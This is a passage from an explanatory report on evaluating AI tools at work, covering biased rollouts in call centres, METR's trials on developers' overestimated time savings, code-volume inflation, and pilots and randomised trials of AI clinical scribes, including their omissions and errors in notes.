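The same calculation gives the wrong answer in March, when Team B gets the assistant. Team B improves by 0.2, but Team A also improves by 0.2 because it is still learning, so the difference is zero and the assistant appears to do nothing for Team B. The error arises because the comparison group already has the tool and the tool's effect on that group is still growing. Some standard statistical methods automatically include such comparisons in their average. Analysts can avoid this by comparing each new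 group only with people who are still waiting for the tool, although this leaves no comparison for the last group once it gets the tool.

The 66-firm experiment didn't have this problem, even though firms joined at different times, because, as Dillon and colleagues explain, every firm had its own comparison group throughout.

The order of a rollout can also bias the result. If managers start with new recruits, the recruits' improvement with practice will look like an effect of the assistant, just as a struggling team's rebound would if that team went first. This is a particular risk when the main finding is that novices gain most, because novices improve quickly with or without AI. The fair comparison is with equally new agents who don't have the assistant yet.

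Analysts can check whether the groups were improving at the same rate before anyone had the tool. If they were, the comparison is more believable, although a manager may still have chosen the rollout order knowing about an upcoming change, such as a simpler product for one team to support. Randomising the order removes this worry.

Agents still waiting for the assistant may also learn from colleagues who already have it, for instance by copying a well-phrased answer. The comparison group then improves too, so the estimated effect is too small.

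### Experts, novices and the wrong average

When a tool helps some people much more than others, the result of a pilot depends heavily on who is in it. In another invented call centre, 30% of the agents are novices:

| | Novices | Experienced agents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Problems resolved per hour without the assistant | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Problems resolved per hour with it | 1.95 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
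| Improvement | 30% | 4% | 9% |

A manager who wants the assistant to succeed might give it to the best agents, who are confident, reliable and respected by their colleagues. The pilot would then show a 4% improvement, less than half the true figure. An advocate can therefore bias a pilot against the tool they are promoting. A manager who ran the pilot in the training department instead would find a 30% improvement and expect more than three times the real benefit.

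A pilot with a fair mix of agents can still produce the wrong figure if analysts average the percentage gains. In this example, that gives 11.8% instead of 9%, because the large percentage gains go to agents who resolved fewer problems to begin with.

The pilot can have a different proportion of novices from the whole call centre, as long as it includes enough people from both groups and the company reports each group's results separately. The company can then weight the results by each group's actual headcount. It can also see that licences for the 300 novices alone would produce about two thirds of the total gain. This works only if the novices in the pilot resemble other novices, so the company should still choose participants at random within each group.

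The call-centre result may not carry over to other jobs. Support agents handle many similar questions, so an assistant can pass on answers that have worked for skilled colleagues. A new policy adviser faces fewer repeated problems and may not notice when a fluent summary is wrong. Experienced advisers could gain more than new ones because they can check the output quickly.

The benefit to novices may also shrink as they gain experience. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. A three-month pilot among new recruits would look equally impressive in a call centre that constantly replaces departing staff and in an office where people stay for a decade, but the call centre would benefit from the faster learning much more often.

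## Software developers: when estimates and measurements disagree, and when people refuse the comparison

A programmer's output is harder to count than the problems a call centre resolves, so organisations that pilot AI coding assistants often ask developers how much time they saved. The UK government did this in a trial from November 2024 to February 2025. More than 1,000 developers and engineers across 50 departments and agencies used Microsoft's GitHub Copilot or Google's Gemini Code Assist. The government announced the result in a press release titled *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*.

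The 28 days correspond to 56 minutes a day over about 225 working days. A government blog post, *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025), presented the 56 minutes as users' own reports, just before its advice on building a business case. The press release left out that qualification and said coders "have saved almost an hour a day". *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) also reported the 56 minutes as time that participants saved. The Government Digital Service did collect telemetry, but the examples in the blog post, such as daily active users and the share of suggestions that developers accepted, measure how much people used the assistant rather than how long their work took.

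The press release doesn't explain how departments recruited the developers. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) lists 2,500 available licences, and according to the press release developers redeemed about 1,270 of them, or roughly half. The participants were therefore developers who took up a licence when one was available, so the 56 minutes can't be applied to every developer in government.

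Only 65% of participants said they completed tasks faster. If the same people answered both questions and the other 35% saved nothing, the 65% must have saved an average of 86 minutes a day. Developers also used just 15% of the assistants' code without editing it. The government presented this as a sign of care, and it may well be, but editing takes time that users have to remember to subtract from their estimates.

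### A trial that randomised tasks

In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial that compared developers' estimates with their working times. METR recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and paid them $150 an hour. They had an average of five years' experience on their own project.

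Each developer supplied a list of real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers usually recorded their screens, and they logged how long each task took, including the time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

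The study randomly assigned tasks rather than people, so each developer could work both with and without AI, and a fast programmer counted on both sides of the comparison. It also fixed the task list in advance, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task. If a study instead counts finished tasks, a developer who splits one task into three looks more productive.

| Source of the figure | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
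|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Result from logged times | +19% |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. The simple averages showed a 34% slowdown. By chance, the tasks where AI was allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers' adjustment for this reduced the estimate to 19%. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

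The developers also supplied the logged times themselves, but to log a task they only had to know how long they had just spent on it. To estimate a saving, they also had to guess how long the same task would have taken without AI, and this is where they went wrong. They were reasonably good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times both with and without AI (1 would be perfect).

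The recordings offer a possible explanation. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting the AI, reviewing its output, waiting or doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may make time seem to pass faster. A developer could reasonably prefer to keep the tool for that ease even if it saved no time, so the fact that 58% of UK participants would rather not go back to working without AI is weak evidence that it made them faster.

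The UK figure of 56 minutes is about an eighth of a 7.5-hour day. METR's developers misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points. An error a third as large, across the whole day, would cancel the UK saving. But nobody timed the UK coders, so their error could have been larger, smaller or in the other direction.

### Why the slowdown is a result about early 2025

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so perhaps used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects well, so the AI had little to add. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and relied on unwritten conventions that were unavailable to the AI. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

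Most of these conditions are absent when a new employee opens an unfamiliar program or a small team starts one from scratch, and the researchers wrote that AI might speed up such work substantially. They also warned that better models could reverse the result for the same developers on the same projects. The participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that much stronger ones have since replaced. An organisation buying a coding assistant today should not expect a 19% slowdown, but its developers can still be wrong about whether they are faster.

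### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, and by February 2026 its researchers no longer trusted the results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the growing number of developers who declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

According to METR (2026), 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, contributed more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

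The developers who did not take part were probably those who expected the most from AI. Participants had to do about half of their submitted work without it, and one developer from the first trial answered the new invitation with "I'm torn". Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had chosen not to submit certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another said "my head's going to explode if I try to do too much" without AI.

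In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts the time per task to 3.8 hours for eight of them and to one hour for the other two, saving 7.6 of 40 hours in total, or 19%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial covers only the other eight and measures a saving of 5%. That figure is correct for those eight tasks, but random assignment among them cannot make up for the missing two.

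Some developers also abandoned tasks after the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. This damages the comparison. If people give up on the longest tasks only when they can't use AI, the completed tasks without AI will be shorter, making AI look slower than it is.

Keen users can therefore bias an evaluation in either direction, because they volunteer for pilots that give them a new tool but avoid experiments that take away a familiar one. If the people who expect large savings do get them, the covariance in the formula for the bias from joining, Cov(a, s) ÷ ā, is positive in the pilot and negative in the experiment.

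That last condition needs checking, because developers in the first trial had expected savings and got a slowdown. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyses the second experiment's data and suggests that expectations had become somewhat more informative. The time saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 6% overall. TFD chose the one-hour threshold to lean towards large effects and didn't calculate margins of error, so the difference is only suggestive.

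TFD then assumed that half of all developers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones in the data. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%. TFD offered this as a rough illustration of how much selection might matter. The assumption is probably generous, since METR thought selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. METR still considered its own estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit to these developers.

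Other changes make the second experiment hard to compare with the first. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people who would have worked without AI for more money. Only ten of the original 16 developers came back, so part of the change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving may reflect who returned. Timing tasks had also become harder, because some developers set an AI agent to work on one task and did something unrelated while they waited. If they logged the whole wait, they overstated the time the task took with AI.

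METR concluded, mainly from conversations with participants, that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Its data provided only very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

In November 2026, METR published a pilot with a different design, in which nobody had to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All of them had eight hours to make the same program for training an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants had less reason to refuse, and they couldn't choose their tasks. But the pilot compared two AI models on one task that the researchers picked, so it can't show how much either model adds to a developer's ordinary week.

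### Gains in the diaries, none in the telemetry

In summer 2023, two years before METR's first trial, GitHub Copilot was available at a large software company but not yet widely used, which gave Microsoft researchers a chance to study developers who were new to AI. For the study reported in *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) invited 10,000 of the company's engineers, chosen at random, but only 337 completed the first survey, 228 qualified and agreed to join, and 106 (about 1% of those invited) remained in the final analysis.

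The researchers randomly split the engineers who had no real experience of Copilot into two groups. One group got access and instructions for three weeks, and the other had to avoid generative AI. Engineers who already used Copilot carried on as a third group. Everyone received a short daily diary, and the researchers collected telemetry from the six weeks before the experiment and the three weeks of the experiment itself.

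Among engineers who got Copilot, average agreement that AI coding tools were useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51 on a five-point scale, and agreement that they liked using the tools rose from 2.72 to 3.61. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly. In the closing survey, the engineers most often said that AI had changed their work by saving time or making them more productive.

The paper's abstract says that 84% of participants reported positive changes in their daily work, but in the results section the 84% is a share of mentions in written comments. The researchers sorted 99 comments into themes, which gave 129 mentions, and 84% of these were positive. A person who listed three benefits could count three times, so the share of satisfied people may have been higher or lower than 84%.

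The telemetry showed no such gain. The researchers compared how much each group shifted on six measures, including code changes, proposed changes submitted for review, and time spent in development tools. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. On every measure, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed half the time or more.

The study may have missed a gain. Three weeks is a short time to learn a tool, and the diaries recorded days of meetings or planning with no coding. The statistical test for code changes had only a 6% chance of detecting the effect the researchers were looking for. They report very high power for several other measures, but also suggest that the sample may have been too small. They published no confidence intervals, which would have shown how large a gain the study could have missed.

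About a quarter of the engineers in each group didn't follow their instructions. Some without Copilot tried AI tools, and some with it never used it. Butler and colleagues excluded them, which partly undid the randomisation. They had balanced the groups by gender, but the final comparison group had 3 women among 29 people and the Copilot group 10 among 35. Engineers who drop out because they are too busy to try a new tool may also differ from those who stay in less visible ways.

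The researchers could instead have kept everyone in their randomly assigned group. With 75% of one group and 25% of the other using AI, use would differ by 50 percentage points, so the effect of being offered the tool would be half the effect on users. This smaller effect would have been harder to detect, but the groups would have remained comparable.

### More code is not always more software

Studies that count output usually report better results for AI than METR's first trial did. Cui and co-authors ran randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, and found that AI had a positive effect on developers' routine work. Becker and colleagues cite three earlier field studies, two of them randomised trials, in which output rose by 14% to 51%. These studies measured ordinary work rather than a laboratory exercise, so they give good reason not to treat the slowdown among METR's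 16 specialists as typical.

They counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review). AI can raise all of these counts without any increase in useful work, because it may write longer code for the same function or make it easier to submit work in smaller pieces. In METR's first trial, time logs showed that developers took longer when they could use AI, yet they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. A pilot that counted lines would have reported this as a large gain.

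METR researcher Kwa (2026) looked more closely at ten developers from that trial who had completed tasks of both kinds. Their code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long on tasks where AI was allowed. Kwa wanted to know how to interpret a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The simplest of Kwa's models is

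U = M^β

where

- U is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises;
- M is the factor by which code output rises;
- β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI.

In the model, AI speeds up only coding. If coding took half of the time, eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much total output, since the square root of 8 is about 2.8. If the new code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which Kwa calls a "sketchy" central estimate from the 2025 trial, there is only 4.4 times as much useful code and 2.1 times as much total output. Kwa thinks the true figure at Anthropic is probably above 2, but notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Even under Kwa's assumptions, the headline figure of eight is about three or four times the gain in output.

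Extra code also has to pass review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both simple assistants and more independent AI agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarises a similar finding that developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching rise in new software released.

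A pilot that gives an agent to a few developers may miss this bottleneck in code review. Their colleagues can absorb some extra reviewing, and the time they spend on it doesn't appear in the users' results. After a full rollout, everyone produces more code and the same people have to review it.

### What self-estimates can still be used for

METR still collects self-reports. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders (METR, 2026). The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

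Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on extra work once they have AI, as the Department for Business and Trade's diaries showed. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, which METR published in May 2026, distinguishes the gain on the tasks people did before AI, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. Suppose a developer spends 36 hours a week on core work and, working 1.25 times as fast as before, finishes what would once have taken 45 hours. In the other four hours, the developer builds dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 125 hours without AI, so the developer is 3.1 times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as seven hours of core work, the week's output is worth 52 hours of core work at the old pace instead of 40, or 1.3 times as much. The developer could truthfully report either figure, but a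 finance team should budget on the lower one.

METR doubted the size of even the value estimates. Only about 2% of the people it invited by email responded. It looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that knowing about the earlier gap between belief and measurement made the staff's answers more accurate, although it may have made them too cautious.

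It would be a mistake to correct such surveys by subtracting the 39-point gap from METR's first trial, because that gap was measured in 16 people using early-2025 tools. METR knew of no other study that had compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same outcome. An organisation could measure its own correction by timing a random sample of tasks with and without AI and asking the same developers how much time they think they saved. The correction would need updating as the tools and the work changed.

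Without such a check, estimates are more useful for comparing tasks than for setting a budget. METR's developers could predict which tasks would take long, and in the second experiment savings were somewhat larger on the tasks where they expected the most help. A manager can use such estimates to decide which work to measure first. Asking the same people the same questions again may also show whether their experience has changed, although a change in their expectations can shift their answers in the same way. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, but they gave both answers in the same survey, so the 2025 figure depends on memory.

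Surveys are also the natural way to study opinions. Butler and colleagues wanted to know whether developers would like Copilot, which a rating measures directly. Survey answers can help an organisation predict who will use a tool, who needs training and who would resent losing it.

Questions about the evaluation itself may be the most useful. METR's researchers had to ask developers to find out that they were withholding tasks, because tasks that were never submitted did not appear in the time logs.

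## AI note-taking in clinics: volunteer pilots compared with randomised trials

An AI scribe records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician checks, corrects and files in the patient's electronic record. The software turns speech into text, and a language model summarises what belongs in the note. Because the scribe interprets the conversation as well as transcribing it, it can leave out a detail, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent something, as the review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns.

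Hospitals have tested AI scribes in both volunteer pilots and randomised trials, which allows a direct comparison. Record systems also log how long clinicians spend writing notes, so researchers don't have to rely on users' estimates.

### The Great Ormond Street pilot

From May 2024 to April 2025, Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, led an NHS pilot of an AI scribe made by the start-up Tortus. The hospital's innovation unit, GOSH DRIVE, wrote the evaluation, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It covers more than 17,000 consultations at nine sites, but the main results come from 2,095 of them, about half of which used the scribe.

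At five of the sites, a local project lead recruited clinicians. Observers sat in the room and timed what each clinician did in about ten consultations without the scribe and then about ten with it. The median share of a consultation spent on direct care rose from 70% to 86.5%, and the median consultation shortened from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes.

HTN's *GOSH goes live with AI scribe in outpatient services* (2025) reported a 23.5% increase in direct patient interaction time. That is the relative rise in the share of the consultation, not in minutes. Since consultations also became shorter, direct care went from about 12.9 to 14.6 minutes, a rise of 13.5%. (Multiplying medians is only approximate.)

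The definition of direct care also favours the scribe. It covers only time when the doctor talks to or examines the patient without doing anything else, so talking while typing does not count. A tool that takes over the typing raises this measure almost automatically. Undivided attention is worth having, but patients' overall satisfaction did not change significantly. Satisfaction was already high, and only about three in ten patients filled in the survey.

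The observers didn't time work done after the patient had gone, so they missed any later corrections to the draft. But clinicians reported finishing more of their notes by the end of the session, which suggests that they weren't simply postponing the work.

Of the 120 clinicians who started at these five sites, GOSH DRIVE analysed 104. The other 16 had too few observed consultations or didn't follow the protocol. Even if the scribe had made no difference to them, the average gain in direct care would fall only from 14 to 12 percentage points. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger weakness, because every clinician worked first without the scribe and then with it.

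The evaluators had ties to the product. The hospital had worked with Tortus since 2023, and the evaluation lists the company as a collaborator. NHS England sponsored the pilot, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits*. NHS England's national clinical lead for AI sat on the evaluation team. Tortus advertises, in a single sentence on its website, that it "co-ran" the evaluation and that the evaluation was independent.

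### Forty-seven minutes a shift

In a separate part of the pilot, 24 clinicians used the scribe in the emergency department at St George's Hospital. GOSH DRIVE reported that documentation took 6 minutes per patient instead of 12, which saved 47 minutes a shift. The York Health Economics Consortium, an outside research group, projected £658 million in extra clinical capacity across England's emergency doctors, assuming that they would spend 80% of the time saved on seeing more patients.

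TORTUS calls the measure "time to first documentation" on its page about the same results. If that label is right, the first note appeared six minutes sooner, which isn't the same as six minutes less work. The department also recorded 13.4% more patients per shift. This is a better measure because it counts output, but it depends on how many patients arrive and how ill they are.

Soon afterwards, Cole (2026) left out these reservations in *The NHS Just Published the Best AI Productivity Benchmarks of 2026*, telling business readers that the 47 minutes were "not pilot-programme numbers dressed up as outcomes" and recommending them as evidence for buying office assistants.

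### Twenty-two seconds at a US medical group

The Permanente Medical Group in Northern California let its doctors choose whether to use an AI scribe. From October 2023 to December 2024, 7,260 doctors used it in 2,576,627 consultations, according to *AI scribes save 16K documentation hours at Permanente Medical Group* (Becker's Hospital Review). The American Medical Association's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* (2025) puts the total time saved at 15,791 hours.

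The time saved works out to 22 seconds per use, or about 2.2 hours per doctor over as long as 15 months. The average per doctor is low partly because many doctors barely used the scribe. Kaiser Permanente counted nearly 3,500 doctors, slightly under half, who used it in at least 100 consultations. An article about the early roll-out was headlined *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. At 22 seconds per use, a doctor would need more than 160 consultations a day to save an hour.

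The group's chief technology officer and chief information officer helped to evaluate the tool and co-wrote *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney, Gayre and colleagues, 2024). Their involvement could have introduced advocacy bias, though the group later published figures showing how small the saving per use was.

### Why heavy users look so successful

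The group's heavy users saved two and a half times as much time per note as lighter users. On its website, Permanente Medicine, the group calls this a "dose response" and reports the researchers' conclusion that more doctors should be encouraged to use the scribe. In a drug trial, a dose response means that a larger dose, set by the researchers, has a larger effect. These doctors chose how much to use the scribe, and those who gained most had the best reason to keep using it.

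In an invented example, a psychiatrist and a urologist each see 100 patients a week. Psychiatric appointments are mostly conversation, so an AI scribe saves the psychiatrist a minute per note. The urologist writes short, standard notes, so the scribe saves ten seconds on each.

| | Uses a week | Saving per use | Saving a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | 80 | 60 seconds | 80 minutes |
| Urologist now | 10 | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
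| Urologist after a campaign, as the manager expects | 80 | 60 seconds | 80 minutes |
| Urologist after a campaign, in fact | 80 | 10 seconds | 13 minutes |

A manager who sees only the first two rows may conclude that the urologist needs encouragement. Actual use at Permanente is at least consistent with this. Becker's Hospital Review lists mental health among the specialties most likely to use the scribe and urology among the least likely.

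Practice may also make doctors faster, in which case part of the dose response is real. The group could test this by giving extra training to randomly chosen light users and comparing the change in their note-writing time with that of the other light users.

Doctors also choose which patients to use a scribe for. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Preiksaitis and co-authors in which a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of the consultations that used a scribe. Documentation took 28% less time in those consultations, but doctors tended to use the scribe for less urgent patients who didn't need an interpreter. Notes for these patients may have been quicker to write anyway.

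### The randomised trials

Two trials published in late 2025 compared AI scribes with ordinary note-taking. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe for two months. UCLA and the US National Institutes of Health paid for the trial, and its lead author was UCLA Health's chief AI officer.

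In a 24-week trial at the University of Wisconsin, 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all received an AI scribe made by Abridge, in random order. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) state that Abridge provided no funding. However, three Abridge employees co-wrote the trial's protocol, *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025).

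The table gives the effect of being offered each scribe, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Wisconsin estimates come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

| | DAX Copilot, UCLA | Nabla, UCLA | Abridge, Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use among those with access | 33.5% of visits | 29.5% of visits | Median of 71% of notes |
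| Time spent on notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −22 minutes a day (−33 to −10) |
| Exhaustion score | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.44 (−0.62 to −0.25) |

The exhaustion scores use different five-point scales. UCLA measured work exhaustion alone, while Wisconsin combined it with feeling detached from other people at work.

In a newer trial at Duke University, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026, *Comparing ambient scribes*) compared two scribes by giving 160 clinicians both in random order. One saved about three minutes more a day on notes than the other. Burnout scores fell with both, but because everyone had a scribe, the trial can't show how much of that fall would have happened without one.

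### The comparison group speeds up too

A simple before-and-after pilot can overstate how much time an AI scribe saves, as UCLA's comparison group shows. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors with the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. In a before-and-after pilot, all 41 seconds would have been attributed to Nabla. But doctors without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster, so the gain over the comparison group was only 23 seconds.

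The same thing may have happened at Great Ormond Street, where consultations shortened by a minute and a half. Nobody can tell how much of that would have happened anyway. An earlier, smaller pilot there found no change in consultation length.

The 23-second saving is an average over all of a doctor's notes, including the roughly 70% written without the scribe. If Nabla did not affect those notes, it saved about 78 seconds per use. The same calculation gives about 13 seconds for DAX. Permanente's 22 seconds per use lies between the two, so its measured saving was not inflated relative to the trial's results. However, the margins of error are wide. For Nabla, the data are consistent with a saving of anywhere from about 16 seconds to two and a half minutes per use.

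Each UCLA doctor assigned to Nabla saw roughly 300 patients during the trial, so an average saving of 23 seconds per note comes to about two hours in two months.

### Randomised volunteers are still volunteers

All three trials, at UCLA, Wisconsin and Duke, relied on volunteers. UCLA recruited doctors through department-wide emails and referrals from leaders, according to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper. At Wisconsin, department leaders sent surveys to find eligible staff, and participants had to be willing to use the scribe, complete the training and own an Apple device.

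In the Wisconsin trial, as in the 66-firm Copilot experiment, random assignment did not remove the bias caused by who chose to join. The results therefore apply best to a hospital that gives AI scribes to trained staff who want them. A hospital that buys them for everyone should expect less use and probably a smaller average saving.

UCLA's participants were keen, but they used their scribes in only about a third of visits. Keen participants may not benefit much either. In the Duke trial, time spent on records outside working hours barely changed, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the selection of participants might be one reason. For instance, if volunteers already finish most of their work on time, they have few evening hours left to save.

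### Did the pilots overstate the time saved?

Both kinds of study gave similar results when they used logs. Rotenstein and co-authors compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe at five US academic centres with about 6,770 colleagues who did not. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that documentation time fell by 16 minutes more per eight scheduled hours among adopters. This reduction was smaller than the 22 minutes per eight-hour day in the Wisconsin trial, even though the adopters had chosen to use the scribe.

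The comparison with non-adopters could still be biased. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* notes that the two groups were imperfectly matched. A similar study, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, adjusted for recorded differences but warned that users might still be generally more inclined than non-users to adopt new technology. Such differences could have raised or lowered the estimates, or largely cancelled out.

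Estimates of time saved were much less reliable when made from memory. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot at a medical group in Hawaii, most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic. In the logs, time spent on notes fell by an average of 13.6 minutes a day, or 68 minutes over five days. The researchers analysed the logs of only the 45 heaviest users out of 79, so the average saving for all participants was probably smaller. The survey and the logs also covered somewhat different work, which may account for part of the gap.

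As with office writing tasks, the largest time savings came from simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, time spent on notes fell by 69% in simulated consultations.

The time savings recorded in the pilots' logs therefore don't appear to have been overstated, but those in the participants' estimates and several of the headlines were. The time saved also depends on what an AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a small pilot by Morey and co-authors that compared an AI scribe with human ones. For adult patients, doctors spent 4.3 minutes on notes with the AI scribe and 1.8 with a human. A hospital might still prefer the AI because it costs less. After its trial, Wisconsin cut the number of staff using remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and saved $4.4 million.

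### Feeling better without saving time

DAX saved no detectable time in the UCLA trial, yet its users reported less exhaustion than the comparison group. Their score for the workload of note-taking fell by 39.9 points on a scale of 0 to 400, slightly more than with Nabla, which did save time. A scribe may make the work less tiring even if it takes just as long, because the doctor no longer has to remember everything while listening. An evaluation that measures only time would miss this benefit.

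The Hawaii pilot found time savings but no significant change in burnout. In the study at the five academic centres, the researchers thought the time savings were too small to fully explain the changes in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham, a hospital system whose chief health information officer took part.

One of the most favourable pilot results comes from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study at six US health systems. The proportion of clinicians reporting burnout fell by a quarter in 30 days, from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study also reports this as 74% lower odds, which could be mistaken for a 74% fall in the number of burnt-out clinicians. The study had no comparison group, and only 272 of 451 participants completed both surveys. If burnout had not changed among the others, the drop across all participants would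 be about 8 percentage points rather than 13.

Wisconsin's before-and-after figures were even more favourable. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and 99.7% of the surveys were completed. The two studies measured slightly different things, but the randomised trial gives no reason to think the pilot exaggerated the improvement among willing users.

In the trials, as in the pilots, everyone knew who had the scribe. A doctor who hoped for one and was assigned to the comparison group may feel worse, and a doctor who got one may give hopeful answers. Logs avoid this problem, but they don't record exhaustion. Professional fulfilment, the other main measure in the Wisconsin trial, did not improve significantly, which suggests that participants weren't giving favourable answers to every question.

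Results elsewhere may also be less favourable. The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) pooled studies of burnout and calculated the range in which a new study's result would probably fall. That range included the possibility of no benefit.

### Wrong and missing content

Great Ormond Street tested the quality of notes less strictly as its evaluation grew. In simulated consultations, assessors rated 43% of ordinary notes and 100% of the AI scribe's notes as good or very good. In the first pilot with real patients, quality did not improve consistently, and the assessors often disagreed. For the nine-site pilot, GOSH DRIVE stopped scoring the notes and asked clinicians for their views instead.

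Those clinicians were no more satisfied with the accuracy or completeness of their notes than before. The evaluation's executive summary nevertheless lists "improved satisfaction with time, attention, and documentation accuracy" among the key findings. Its later chapters, however, report that the scribe sometimes left out or misstated medication names, important symptoms and concerns about a child's safety. One emergency clinician complained that the scribe seemed to invent the number of times a child had vomited.

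On average, UCLA's doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild safety event in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe, which is too little data to draw firm conclusions about rare serious harm.

Omissions are especially easy for doctors to miss because, unlike invented symptoms, they leave nothing in the draft to question. A doctor who checks the draft at the end of a busy clinic may have forgotten the detail the scribe left out. An independent clinician could find these omissions by comparing a random sample of recordings with the signed notes.

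Permanente ran quality checks as well as a satisfaction survey. Permanente Medicine reports that the checks informed executives' decision to continue the roll-out and helped the supplier improve the product.

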